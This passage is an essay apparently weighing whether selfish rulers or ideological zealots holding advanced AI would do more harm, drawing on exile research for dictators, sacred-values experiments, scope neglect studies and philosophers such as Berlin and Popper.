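Some threats would fail, and the people who made them might carry them out. An egoist has no reason to do so except to protect his reputation, but a zealot may have wanted to do it anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future even if it used only a small fraction of resources, since suffering may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for it. They also expect people with the best values to make fewer threats, and therefore to lose more to extortion. They have not studied the subject closely, and say little has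 been published on it, partly because researchers worry about giving people ideas.

### Dictators who went into exile

Governments have long offered embattled dictators this kind of deal, a comfortable life abroad in return for giving up power. Exile partly solves the problem of trust, because the ruler can rely on another state for protection instead of on successors who may want revenge. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2017) traced every dictator who had gone into exile since 1946 and counted 52 host countries, of which the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Argentina and France had taken the most. In 1986, the United States flew Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to Hawaii to avert a massive crackdown on protesters.

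Yahya Jammeh of Gambia accepted a similar offer in January 2017. He had lost an election and refused to leave, and neighbouring states threatened to send in troops. The African Union, the United Nations and the West African regional bloc then jointly pledged to respect his "security and rights" and not to punish any African country that took him in. He chose Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that had not joined the International Criminal Court. It is hard to say whether the threat or the guarantee persuaded him to leave.

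Such guarantees became less reliable after 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compared leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with those who had not. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at nearly the same rate. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have been about one-sixth as likely to go into exile as the others.

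In *The Price of Justice*, a 2014 conference draft of the research, Krcmaric treated a leader as culpable from the year the state began a campaign that intentionally killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. He then estimated each leader's chance of going into exile in a given year, controlling for the intensity of any civil war, attempted revolutions, democracy and how closely the leader's country voted with the West at the United Nations.

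| Period | Leader-years | Coefficient for culpable leaders (standard error) | Odds of exile relative to other leaders | 95% confidence interval for those odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1997 | 5,257 | −0.074 (0.269) | 0.93 | 0.55 to 1.57 |
| 1998–2010 | 2,224 | −2.100 (0.851) | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.65 |

The last two columns are calculated from the coefficients and standard errors. In the later period, the data fit anything from a modest fall in the odds of exile to a fall of more than 97%, because few leaders go into exile in any given year. The direction of the change is clearer than its size. The end of the Cold War does not seem to explain the change, since Krcmaric found no gap between the two groups from 1989 to 1997 either. The draft also found that civil wars lasted longer under culpable leaders, but only after 1998.

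These results are the best available evidence that the credibility of a guarantee affects whether rulers leave. Leaders who had not committed atrocities could still leave safely after 1998, and they kept doing so at nearly the same rate. For example, during the Arab Spring, Ben Ali of Tunisia had not used overwhelming force against protesters, and he fled. Gaddafi of Libya faced an international arrest warrant and fought until he was killed, although several states had offered him sanctuary.

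Bashar al-Assad of Syria was another of Krcmaric's examples of a brutal ruler who clung to power. He fled to Moscow in December 2024, after more than a decade of civil war. According to Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition*, he is reportedly enjoying fine dining and video games there. Even a ruler with Assad's record can find refuge if a powerful state is willing to ignore international courts.

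In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), Krcmaric argues that the threat of prosecution makes guilty leaders fight longer civil wars but deters some leaders from committing atrocities. Restoring a safe, comfortable exit for every tyrant would weaken that deterrent. Amnesties raise the same problem, and Kim (2024), who studies the exile of rebel leaders, finds that international law increasingly restricts amnesties as a way to settle conflicts.

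The ruler may also break the bargain. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023) argue in *I'll Be Back?* that exiled leaders can destabilise the countries they left, and test this against data on civil conflicts, coups and protests. Many deposed leaders later go home and re-enter politics, according to *Returning home to politics* (2026). A buyer who wants a ruler gone for good therefore needs a way to keep him out.

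Exile also requires a state beyond the reach of the ruler's enemies. If one coalition controlled the most powerful AI systems, a defeated rival might have nowhere to go, and so nobody outside the coalition to guarantee his safety.

### A cash prize for stepping down

The Sudanese-born telecoms billionaire Mo Ibrahim's foundation awards a prize to former African heads of state or government, worth $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. According to Business Standard's *No Ibrahim Prize awarded for African leadership*, winners must have been democratically elected, served their constitutional term, shown exceptional leadership and left office within the previous three years. Gebeye (2021) explains in *Beyond Term Limits* that the prize is meant to ease what the legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau called "the end game problem", in which a president who respects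 a term limit gives up power and privileges at once in return for an uncertain gain in reputation.

The committee has rarely awarded the prize. The winners through 2024 were Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, Festus Mogae of Botswana, Pedro Pires of Cape Verde, Hifikepunye Pohamba of Namibia, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger. Nelson Mandela received an honorary award. In March 2025, the Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025) announced that nobody had won for 2024, the fourth year in a row without a winner.

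Nobody has shown that the prize money changes what leaders do. *Mo Ibrahim does not have all the answers* (2021), published in Africa Is a Country and The Elephant, found no proof of any effect and argued that the prize never came close to what a president can make in office. In *Mo's money*, the economist Chris Blattman contrasted Chissano, who stepped down after two terms, with Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, who seemed a perfect candidate for the prize until he ran for a third. But both men had made their choices before Ibrahim launched the prize in late 2006, so neither case is evidence of whether it works.

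The prize is a poor test of whether a guaranteed share could buy off a ruler. Its rules exclude dictators, and $5 million is small beside the wealth that some rulers have stolen. Even a leader who leaves office properly can't be sure of winning, because the committee may decide that his record was not exceptional. A guaranteed share would have to be much larger, and the ruler would have to be certain of getting it.

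### Whether ideologues leave less often

If the argument about zealots is right, ideological rulers should accept safe exits less often than selfish ones. Nobody appears to have measured this. Krcmaric's models do not include the leader's ideology, and the famous exiles are a poor sample. Marcos, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti and Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire were all known for enriching themselves, which fits the prediction. But Mengistu Haile Mariam, who ran a Marxist regime in Ethiopia and killed many thousands of people, fled to Zimbabwe in 1991 as rebels approached his capital.

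In Krcmaric's data, leaders responsible for mass killings went into exile about as often as other leaders before 1998, when hardly anyone feared prosecution. This is weak, indirect evidence against the prediction that zealots refuse to leave. If they do refuse, and also commit a large share of mass killings, leaders responsible for such killings should have gone into exile less often than others. But the confidence interval is wide, and many of those leaders may have killed to stay in power rather than for a doctrine. Researchers could test the prediction more directly by classifying the same leaders by ideology and comparing those who faced similar threats and had committed similar crimes.

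## Well-meaning zealots and single visions of the good

A ruler might want nothing for himself, hate nobody and sincerely want the best for everyone. A comfortable exile wouldn't tempt him, and he would have a use for every planet he could get. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* wouldn't quite count him as a fanatic, because its definition includes hatred of an out-group. It argues that without such hatred, nobody has a motive for mass harm. But people can do mass harm without wanting to, and several twentieth-century writers thought that good intentions could lead to it if the people who had them were certain and powerful.

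### Treatment without a limit

C. S. Lewis, in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, attacked the idea that courts should sentence criminals only to deter or cure them, and not because they deserve it. If a judge sentences a thief according to what he deserves, the punishment is limited, because a small theft deserves only a small punishment. If the aim is to cure him, experts can hold him until they decide he is cured. Few people can contradict a specialist about whether a treatment works, though anyone can object that a sentence is unjust.

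Lewis then compared robber barons with "omnipotent moral busybodies". He argued that a baron's cruelty may sometimes let up and his greed may eventually be satisfied, but people who torment us for our own good "will torment us without end" because their consciences approve. This argument combines premise 1 with Bentham's point about conscience. But Lewis offered no evidence about real barons, and said only that living under them "may be better".

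Lewis proposed a return to retribution, which is one of the main dangers in the modern argument. The two positions are compatible if the real danger is punishment without a limit. A fanatic who thinks heretics deserve eternal pain has abandoned proportion, and so has a reformer who will treat them until they conform. The reformer at least regards their pain as a drawback. He would switch to a painless cure if he had one, and he stops when the patient agrees with him or, as Lewis noted, learns to fake it. With advanced technology, he might edit people's minds until they agreed, which would cause no suffering but might leave little of what they had cared about.

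### Final solutions and blueprints

In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1988) described the reasoning that if a perfect and permanent society is possible, almost any sacrifice to achieve it is justified, and anyone who resists is delaying the happiness of every later generation. He attributed this reasoning to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, but rejected its premise because he thought that genuine goods such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy conflict, so no society could have all of them in full. With a million planets, the conflict would be less severe because one world could favour liberty and another equality, but a ruler with a single vision would not allow them to differ.

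In an earlier lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin observed that once people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those. A ruler who was sure of his ends and had obedient AI would be in nearly that position, and might treat other people's objections as technical obstacles. Berlin also warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what they actually say.

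Karl Popper (1940), in *Ideal and reality in society*, made a more practical objection. Rebuilding a whole society disrupts many people's lives for years, so even a benevolent dictator has to ignore many complaints and suppress some. But he needs those complaints to learn whether his measures are hurting the people he wants to help. The project will probably also outlast him, and if his successors want a different society, people will have suffered for nothing.

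Popper argued in *Utopia and Violence* that science cannot determine which ideal society is best, so people who disagree about it may have no way to settle the matter except by force. A planner who needs everyone to pursue the same aim for decades also has to keep crushing rival aims. Popper recommended fighting concrete evils such as poverty and disease instead, because the people who suffer from them can describe what is wrong and others can usually agree that it is bad.

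In *We can work it out*, J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) replies that Popper left out the options between small repairs and total reconstruction. Some problems are so entangled that solving one makes another worse. A society that accepts only small improvements can get stuck, like a climber who always walks uphill and ends up on a low peak. But Alexander agrees with Popper that planners cannot know enough to design a whole society, since the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Its undertakers had to make the planned number of coffins even when fewer people died. Its factories made chandeliers so heavy that they were at risk of falling, because planners measured success by the amount of material used.

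Advanced AI might overcome some of this ignorance by forecasting the effects of a plan and detecting misery that nobody dared to report. It would be less help to a ruler who did not want to hear that his goal was wrong. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to the way politicians choose advisers who roughly share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice.

### The cost of a near miss

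People with very different ideals can often agree about what to do next. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to break down as people gain more power to reshape the world. The person who values only pleasure might eventually fill planets with minds in uniform bliss, which the other would consider nearly worthless. A mistaken ideal that does little damage when a charity holds it may therefore waste almost everything if it guides someone who controls a galaxy.

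In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most achievable value probably lies in a narrow range of futures. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so the average product is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48.

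Suppose a ruler scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.03 on the fifth, perhaps because he mistreats digital minds that he wrongly believes have no feelings. The product is 0.024, so this one mistake eliminates nearly all the value. Averaging the factors instead of multiplying them would give 0.77. The conclusion depends heavily on whether success in one respect can make up for failure in another. Moorhouse and MacAskill find multiplication plausible because a person whose life is going well in every other way can still be miserable from chronic pain or severe depression.

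Applying one vision everywhere does not in itself lower the expected value. Suppose each vision has a 10% chance of being right and is otherwise worthless. A ruler who applies his to a million planets can expect 100,000 planets' worth of value, and so can ten rulers together if they have independent visions and 100,000 planets each. But there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is right, and if the others recognise the success and copy it, the expected value rises from 10% of the maximum to 65%. A sole ruler who tolerates no experiments gives up that chance to learn. Recognising success may be difficult, however, because people can be content in a future that falls far short of what was possible.

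### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to make China prosperous within a few years. Officials merged peasant households into huge communes and took farmers from the fields to make steel in backyard furnaces. About 30 million people died in the famine that followed, although estimates range from roughly 15 million to more than 45 million. Most of the dead were peasants who were supposed to benefit from the campaign, though Mao also had many enemies and was not a zealot free of hatred.

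Officials risked punishment for reporting ordinary harvests, so they competed to report enormous ones. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the real figure was about 200 million. In 1959, the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes. The state collected nearly 40% of it, though it sold some back to the countryside. It exported about 4 million tonnes, enough to feed roughly 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

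In July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap but warned of exaggeration and "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". Mao had already begun to relax some of the policies, but he treated the letter as an attack. He dismissed Peng and started a purge of "right opportunists", which taught other officials not to report hunger. The death rate peaked the following year. Popper had described a very similar process in 1940, in which a planner silences the people who could tell him that the plan is failing.

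Self-interest was a cause as well as certainty. Mao was protecting his position, and officials lied to protect theirs, as they might under a purely selfish dictator. But ideology made the lies easier to believe. If collective farming was bound to produce more food, a shortage seemed to mean that peasants were hiding grain, and officials beat people to make them hand it over. In 1961 and 1962, other leaders imported grain, reduced the state's demands and let peasants farm private plots again. Mao went along with this partly because he still needed the party to run the country, whereas a ruler with obedient machines could have continued the earlier policies.

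### Bankman-Fried and repeated bets

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, talked in probabilities rather than certainties. He was a utilitarian who said he was making money to give it away. He argued that spending on his own comfort had sharply diminishing returns, but that money for good causes had almost linear returns because there would always be more people to help. He concluded that he should take much bigger risks than someone who was getting rich for himself.

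In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play. When Cowen asked whether playing double or nothing repeatedly would end in ruin, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to something enormously valuable. The table shows what would happen if he staked everything each time.

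| Number of bets | Chance that anything survives | Earths if he wins every bet | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10^30 | about 10^30 | 7.2 |

Every bet increases the expected number of Earths by 2%, so a player with linear wants never has a reason to stop, and if he keeps betting forever he is virtually certain to lose everything. A player with logarithmic wants who could choose his stake would risk 2% of his holdings each time. After 100 bets he would typically be only about 2% richer, but he could not be wiped out.

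The strategy also depends on getting the odds right. If the true chance of winning were 49%, the expected number of Earths after 100 bets would be 0.13 instead of 7.2. Someone who overestimates his own judgment could do great damage while believing he was following the mathematics.

Bankman-Fried's reasoning is more defensible for an ordinary donor. If one donor loses his fortune, others can carry on, and thousands of donors taking independent, favourable risks would probably do well as a group. But if a ruler who controls everything loses it, nobody else has the resources to carry on. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value in a way that can make a 60% chance of a near-ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction better than a guaranteed future that merely seems wonderful. But they add that taking that gamble on other people's behalf could still be wrong.

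FTX collapsed in November 2022, after billions of dollars of its customers' money went to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Caroline Ellison, who had run the firm, testified that he had talked about being willing to flip a coin if tails would destroy the world and heads would make it more than twice as good. It is hard to tell how much of this he believed. After the collapse, he agreed with a reporter that much but not all of his talk about ethics had been a front. Linear concern for others does not by itself justify fraud, and greed or recklessness might explain his conduct just as well.

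### What an indifferent ruler would waste

None of this makes an egoist a good choice. If only a narrow range of futures is really good, a ruler who isn't aiming for one would have to reach it by luck. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether self-interest could lead there anyway, just as it has helped make humanity rich. Adam Smith's butcher and baker feed other people because they want to be paid. But a ruler whose machines supply everything has no customers to please, and self-interest gives him no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit him. He might even create unhappy lives, such as those of digital servants.

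The loss could be enormous. Suppose a selfish ruler fills 14 planets with happy people and leaves the other 999,986 empty. If each planet of flourishing people is equally valuable, he achieves 0.0014% of what was possible. Someone with linear concern for others would keep filling planets. Popper's advice to fight concrete evils would not give the ruler a reason to do so, since empty planets contain no suffering.

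How bad it is for an egoist to leave space empty depends on population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes. If only people who already exist matter, almost no value is lost as long as he treats them well. If creating happy people is good in itself, nearly all of the potential value is lost. MacAskill takes the second possibility seriously and estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only 5–10% of its potential. He and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a mostly great future is for some people to aim at the good and trade with the rest.

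Suppose a zealot's cause has a 20% chance of being good, which would make the future worth +1, and a 10% chance of being hateful, which would make it worth −1. Otherwise the future is worth 0. The zealot's expected value is 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1, which is higher than the value of about 0 from an egoist who leaves everything empty. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the zealot's expected value becomes 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, and the egoist is much better.

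The two rulers are equal if suffering counts twice as much. MacAskill tentatively estimates that it should count about four to ten times as much, which puts the zealot between −0.2 and −0.8. He still suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing terrible ones, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something bad.

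A zealot who hates nobody is less likely to cause a disaster, but he could still cause one by mistake. If the good he can expect to do is only 0.03, as in the five-factor model, and suffering counts tenfold, then a 0.3% chance of a hateful future, valued at −1, cancels that good.

The egoist's score of zero is also too simple, because even a faint kindness or grudge could decide how he used his surplus. If 15% of selfish rulers were faintly kind and 1% held a faint grudge, their expected score would be +0.05, even with suffering weighted tenfold. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The comparison depends on how often the unlimited wants of both selfish rulers and zealots are kind and how often they are cruel.

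### Conviction without fanaticism

Strong concern for others might do so much good that it matters whether people can have it without becoming fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives Martin Luther King Jr. as an example of someone who did, and credits him with remaining open to evidence and rejecting violence. King accepted the word "extremist" in the letter he wrote from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, and asked whether people would be extremists for hate or for love. He also wrote that a campaign should establish the facts and try to negotiate before it protests, and that anyone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty.

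King had no real doubt that segregation was wrong, so openness cannot mean being ready to give up any belief. Few people would want a ruler who might approve of torture after hearing a clever argument. King's methods would have done less harm than a fanatic's if he had been mistaken, because he and his followers bore much of the hardship their protests caused, and their opponents remained free to answer them. He was also fighting an evil that its victims could describe, as Popper recommended. But King never held political office, so we cannot tell from his example how he would have used unlimited power.

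Philosophers distinguish between wanting particular things that one believes are good and wanting whatever is good, even if it turns out to be something else. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with Alice, who wants to do what is best and would switch causes if she learned that another was better. A fanatic may sincerely believe that he is like Alice, because he thinks he already knows what is best. The difference would appear only when he was shown evidence against his cause and did not switch.

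His willingness to wait might be a more visible sign. Suppose 10,000 years of study would use up a millionth of the available resources but raise a ruler's chance of choosing the right goal from 20% to 21%. That would increase the expected value by about 5%, so a ruler with linear concern for others should accept the delay. If he insisted on remaking every planet immediately, he would have to think he had almost nothing left to learn, or want something besides the good of others, such as seeing his own plan completed.

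Patience makes more sense for empty planets than for people who are already suffering. In "Letter from Birmingham Jail", Martin Luther King Jr. complained that Black Americans had heard "Wait" for years, and that it had almost always meant "Never".

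## Experiments on sacred values, punishment and scale

Researchers can partly test whether a zealot would refuse a generous settlement by offering committed people a deal and recording how they react. Most of this work is about *sacred values*, which people refuse to trade for money or any other material good. It gives fair support to the idea that some believers cannot be bought, but the evidence that their wants keep growing with their means is much weaker.

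### Peace deals with and without money

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) reported the best-known experiments in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Among the settlers, 46% believed that Jews could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Just over half of the students and a large majority of the refugees similarly ruled out any compromise on the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes. The other participants also disliked compromise on these issues but did not rule it out.

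Each participant then read one version of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic version for settlers had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state. Some settlers read a version that added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. Others read a version that added no money, but in which Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return. The basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so this concession had no practical effect.

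Adding money made people who did not hold the issue sacred less angry and less inclined to support violence against the deal, as an economist would expect. Absolutists became angrier, more disgusted and more supportive of violence. In another experiment the incentive was a life of peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism, and absolutist settlers again reacted worse than they did to the basic deal.

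Ginges and colleagues think that absolutists follow a moral rule against putting a price on sacred things. On this view, the offer itself offends them, and a bigger offer makes the offence more blatant, just as a higher bid would not placate a parent who had refused to sell a child. A symbolic concession sets no price, and both sides lose something sacred. It roughly halved the odds of intense anger among absolutist students, and cut the odds of strong support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. Participants did not think the concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so better prospects of peace do not explain the change.

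The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured feelings and support for violence, not behavior. Even so, the results suggest that some absolutists might accept recognition or an apology where they would reject a fortune, and an apology consumes no resources. It would do little to satisfy a zealot whose sacred value is the destruction of his enemies.

Refusing to trade is also too common to be a mark of fanaticism. In a survey of 1,200 Palestinians by Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (*Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*), 91% said they would never compromise on protecting the family, and 86% said the same of fairness to others. Even a thoroughly selfish ruler might refuse to trade away his children's safety.

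### Replications and contrary results

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar experiment, run online with 1,418 Iranians. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both surrender their nuclear energy facilities to the United Nations. Other versions added $40 billion for Iran or threatened it with further sanctions. About 14% of participants said Iran should never stop developing nuclear energy, whatever the benefits. Within that group, both the money and the threat seemed to backfire. When the researchers pooled those two versions, people approved of the deal less than they did of the basic one and expected it to make Iranians angrier.

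A parallel experiment on nuclear weapons, with 579 people, found no backfire among the 75 (13%) who held the weapons programme sacred. But that group was small, and in a direct test the difference between the two programmes fell just short of statistical significance for anger and well short for approval, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, offering money does not always backfire with people who give an absolute refusal on a questionnaire.

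Sheikh and colleagues list further replications in Indonesia, over Islamic law, and in India, over Kashmir and a disputed mosque. Much of this research comes from one circle of collaborators, so outside confirmation would be valuable. Other psychologists have called such values "pseudo-sacred", because people who say "never" will often trade if the stakes are high enough, for instance to save many lives. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, answers that people in real conflicts do give up their lives and families. He also cites experiments in which people refused real money to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on a piece of paper and then burn it, though a researcher's payment is much easier to refuse than vast wealth or power.

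Whole populations seem more flexible than the absolutists within them. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to estimate how each public valued 256 possible deals, and both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals brought practical benefits such as freedom of movement and access to holy sites. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that a concrete future threat to democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. Neither result shows that absolutists would compromise, but a ruler who depends on a wider public might have to compromise.

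### Fighters at the front in Iraq

In northern Iraq in early 2016, Gómez et al. (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, interviewed 56 men who had already risked their lives fighting the Islamic State at the village of Kudilah: 19 Kurdish Peshmerga, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. The researchers were looking for "devoted actors", people who hold a value sacred and feel their identity is inseparable from a group's.

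Researchers asked each fighter to choose between his most important values and his most important groups. Of the 56 fighters, 59% put at least one value above their families. In an online study of 545 Spaniards, more than 77% of those choosing between a value and their family chose the family. Fighters who preferred the value also said they would do more to defend it. More than half of the fighters had been wounded in battle, and the wounded said they were more willing to make sacrifices, which suggests that the answers were sincere.

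The measure of sacrifice counted how many of five things a man would do for his value: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. A high score therefore mixes willingness to suffer with willingness to make others suffer, and a ruler guarded by machines would need only the second.

Being willing to sacrifice everything for a cause also doesn't imply wanting to control everything. Many of these men were fighting for a Kurdish homeland or a united Iraq, either of which would take up only a small part of Earth. Gómez et al. also interviewed captured Islamic State fighters, who had larger ambitions, but there were too few of them for statistical analysis. Atran's later surveys found devoted actors in very different causes. They made up about a fifth of people in Gaza, where the sacred value was Islamic law, and 49% of a sample of Taiwanese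 reservists, emergency workers and others likely to respond to an invasion, for whom the sacred value was democracy.

### Paying to punish when nobody gains

If people punished only to deter, a ruler would have no reason to keep hurting enemies who were already helpless. In the 2000s, the psychologist Kevin Carlsmith and colleagues tested whether people punish to deter by asking them to sentence offenders in invented cases. They independently varied how blameworthy the crime was and how much a harsh sentence would discourage others. The sentences depended strongly on blame and hardly at all on deterrence, although many participants said they approved of deterrence.

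People will also spend their own money to punish others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2002 that most students in a group investment game paid at least once to fine free riders they would never meet again. A fine might still teach the free rider to treat the next group better. Molly Crockett and colleagues removed that possibility in 2014 by letting players impose fines that the target would never learn about. Many players still paid to impose them, including some who had only watched the offence.

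Fear may strengthen the wish to punish people because they deserve it. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* describes two experiments in which reminders of death made people more receptive to arguments that violent reprisals were just, but not to arguments that they were useful. A ruler who feared assassination might respond the same way.

These experiments make it plausible that some rulers would go on punishing people who no longer posed any threat. They don't show that the wish to punish is unlimited. Carlsmith's participants showed a sense of proportion by giving worse crimes longer sentences, and the sums in the games were small. The players were also ordinary people with no particular doctrine, so a selfish ruler might well have the same wish.

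### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Researchers call this insensitivity to scale *scope neglect*. If moral desires really increase so little with scale, a ruler would value a million good planets only slightly more than ten thousand.

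People with professional experience do somewhat better. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, showed US officials descriptions of hypothetical government programmes and asked for the highest cost at which they would support each one. The programmes differed in the number of people helped, the type of benefit and how long it lasted. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 federal employees from 22 agencies took part in 2021.

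Toma and Bell summarised the answers as an elasticity, which is 1 if doubling a programme's impact doubles its value to the respondent and 0 if doubling the impact leaves that value unchanged. Officials scored 0.33 and a sample of 500 members of the public scored 0.21. The researchers also tried two simple aids, a calculator that worked out the yearly cost per person helped and a screen that showed two programmes side by side.

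| Respondents | Elasticity | How much more they value 100 times the impact | Chance of winning at which a ruler would fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird survey | 0.02 | 1.1 times | 91% |
| US public | 0.21 | 2.6 times | 38% |
| US officials | 0.33 | 4.6 times | 22% |
| Officials with calculator | 0.53 | 11 times | 9% |
| Officials comparing side by side | 0.59 | 15 times | 7% |
| Linear wants | 1 | 100 times | 1% |

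The last two columns are calculated from the elasticities. The final one supposes that the same curve describes the satisfaction of the ruler who can accept 1% of the planets or fight for all of them. This is a large extrapolation from a survey about government budgets, but it shows how the shape of the curve affects his choice. None of these groups has wants that are close to linear, so premise 2 looks too strong as a description of ordinary moral concern. But none of the curves has an upper limit, and a ruler whose concern for his cause grew with scale only as fast as an official's concern for a programme would still fight at fairly poor odds.

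The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports the officials' elasticity separately for the number of people reached (0.24) and for how long the effects lasted (0.59). If the same held for punishment, which the study did not test, a retributive ruler might care more about the length of a sentence than about the number of prisoners. Lengthening sentences would also take fewer planets than adding prisoners.

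### Believers and rulers with AI advisers

Defenders of the argument can reply that survey respondents answer quickly about things they barely care about. A devout believer might take numbers seriously, and a ruler could have AI advisers do the arithmetic.

The results for officials partly support the point about advisers. The calculator raised the elasticity by 60% without adding new information, so the low elasticity must come partly from the difficulty of the sums rather than from what officials want. But the aids left elasticity well below 1. They worked by lowering the value people put on weak programmes, according to the World Bank, and did not change later decisions. Such an adviser might persuade a ruler to drop his minor projects without making him want more of the major ones. Nobody appears to have given committed believers an AI adviser and measured whether their demands grew.

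The evidence on believers mostly goes against the reply. Ginges and Atran, in *War as a moral imperative (not just practical politics by other means)*, told 50 American students that a hostile country was holding 100 hostages, and asked how many a rescue plan would have to save to win their support. The average was 58 for a diplomatic plan and 12 for a military one. Nigerians averaged 62 and 27. Palestinians' support for force also depended less on the number saved than their support for diplomacy did, though the gap was smaller. In a separate survey of 656 settlers, willingness to take part in political violence rose with how righteous they thought it was, and was almost unrelated to how effective they thought it was. Sheikh and colleagues add that support for morally mandated violence is insensitive even to the number of enemies it might kill.

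So the best evidence that zealots refuse to trade also suggests that they follow rules instead of adding up quantities. The hostage studies are inconclusive on this point, because someone who would go to war to save 12 people may still much prefer to save 100. A rule can do harm on any scale if machines carry it out. A ruler who orders the imprisonment of every apostate need not care whether there are ten or ten million. Scope neglect would then make him worse, because a larger number of prisoners would not trouble him more.

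Atran writes that the devoted-actor framework does not directly aim to model decisions by elites, although leaders can be devoted actors too. For *Reframing Sacred Values*, researchers interviewed leaders on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict to compare them with their publics. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for 1948, "then we can talk" about negotiating over the right of return. Hamad sounds like the absolutists in the experiments, but a politician has reasons to sound like his followers whatever he privately wants. In Iran, people who held nuclear energy sacred tended to feel closer to the regime, which weakly suggests that such values are more common among people close to power.

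The personal sacrifice involved also differs. Fighters risk their lives and players in punishment games pay from their own winnings, whereas a ruler with obedient machines could pursue a cause or a vendetta while giving up almost nothing. Experiments that measure what people will sacrifice may therefore be weak evidence of what he would do. The officials are the closest to rulers of the people studied, but they were valuing imaginary programmes on a departmental budget.

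## Surveys of how much people want and whom they would punish

A ruler with advanced AI could get almost anything. Nobody appears to have surveyed rulers about what they would ask for, but psychologists have asked thousands of ordinary people how much money they would want in an ideal life and whether they would make evil people suffer forever.

### A lottery with a $100 billion prize

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". Participants answered by choosing among hypothetical lotteries, as Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make the winner the richest person in the world. Every lottery offered the same chance of winning,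 so choosing a smaller prize did not improve the odds.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39%, with Indonesia near the top and the UK below 20%.

These answers support premise 1 more strongly than evidence of ordinary diminishing returns would. Someone who enjoyed each extra dollar less than the last, but still enjoyed it, would choose $100 billion, since it cost no more than the other prizes. Someone who chooses $10 million must think the other $99.99 billion would add nothing or make life worse. Perhaps he worries about kidnappers and begging relatives, or thinks it would look greedy to ask for more. A ruler guarded by obedient machines would have less reason to worry about these things.

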